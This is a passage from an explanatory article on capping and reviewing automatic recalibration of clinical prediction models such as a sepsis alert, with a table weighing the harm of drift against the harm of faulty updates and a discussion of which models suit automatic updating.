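Lee and colleagues favour "bounded adaptation", with stricter reassessment for changes that could affect safety, and the FDA's guidance already suggests guardrails for automatic updates. To see what a limit on these updates can do, suppose the sepsis model has come to underestimate everyone's log-odds by 0.67. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in earlier examples, this lowers sensitivity from 80% to 70%. After two weeks, software makes as much of the correction as its limit allows, and a person approves the rest after two and a half months. In the faulty case, the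 software malfunctions and lowers the scores of a well-calibrated model by as much as the limit allows.

| Largest automatic correction, in log-odds | Extra cases missed because of drift | Extra cases missed per month with a faulty update | Months of faulty operation that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 0 | Not applicable |
| 0.25 | 85 | 17 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 36 | 2.1 |
| No limit | 25 | 100 | 1.0 |

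A limit of 0.5 keeps about three quarters of the benefit of speed and about a third of the harm of a fault. The limit has to apply to the total change since a person last reviewed the model. Otherwise a long series of small corrections could exceed it unnoticed.

The limits can be different for raising and lowering risk estimates. Both lost diagnoses and successful treatment prompted by the alert make software lower its estimates. For a sepsis alert, it would therefore be sensible to let software raise everyone's risk by up to 0.5 but require a person to approve any reduction. A wrong increase would cause at most about 450 more false alerts a month, which ward staff would notice much sooner than missing alerts. However, if sepsis really did become rarer, staff would have to put up with too many alerts for longer.

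A lower limit is also useful, because unnecessary updates caused most of the harm in the break-even calculation. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models with such a limit for hospital patients with covid-19. After every 500 patients, the software checked calibration in the latest 2,000 and updated the model only if the average gap between predicted and observed risk was above 0.03. This reduced the calibration error by about 0.10, and correcting the intercept alone worked almost as well as correcting both the intercept and the slope. A device could combine this rule with a cap, so that it ignores very small errors, corrects moderate ones and passes large ones to a person.

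This arrangement suits recalibration much better than retraining. The guarantee that Feng and colleagues proved for online updating weakens in proportion to the number of values the software can adjust. After 10,000 patients, and leaving out constants, the bound on the extra loss is about 0.002 for an intercept and slope but 0.046 for 100 adjustable values. The original model's average loss in their hospital data was 0.099, so the bound for 100 values would allow the loss to rise by nearly half, which gives patients little protection. People should also keep control of decision thresholds, because Rotalinti and colleagues warn that changing one can greatly affect safety.

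The most plausible candidates for automatic recalibration are models with many outcomes that become known quickly, leave little room for judgement and depend little on what staff do with the prediction. A forecast of how many children will need a bed tomorrow meets all these conditions, though it may not count as a medical device. Among devices, a score that tells patients and their families the estimated chance of survival is a better candidate than one that triggers treatment. A sepsis alert has enough cases, but treatment affects its outcomes and doctors disagree about the diagnosis, so only updates that raise the predicted risk seem suitable for automatic release. The septic shock model's feedback loop makes it a poor candidate even with narrow limits.

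Recalibrating the lung transplant model automatically would gain almost nothing, because a two-week delay for a committee to consider a correction adds very little to the year's wait for outcomes.
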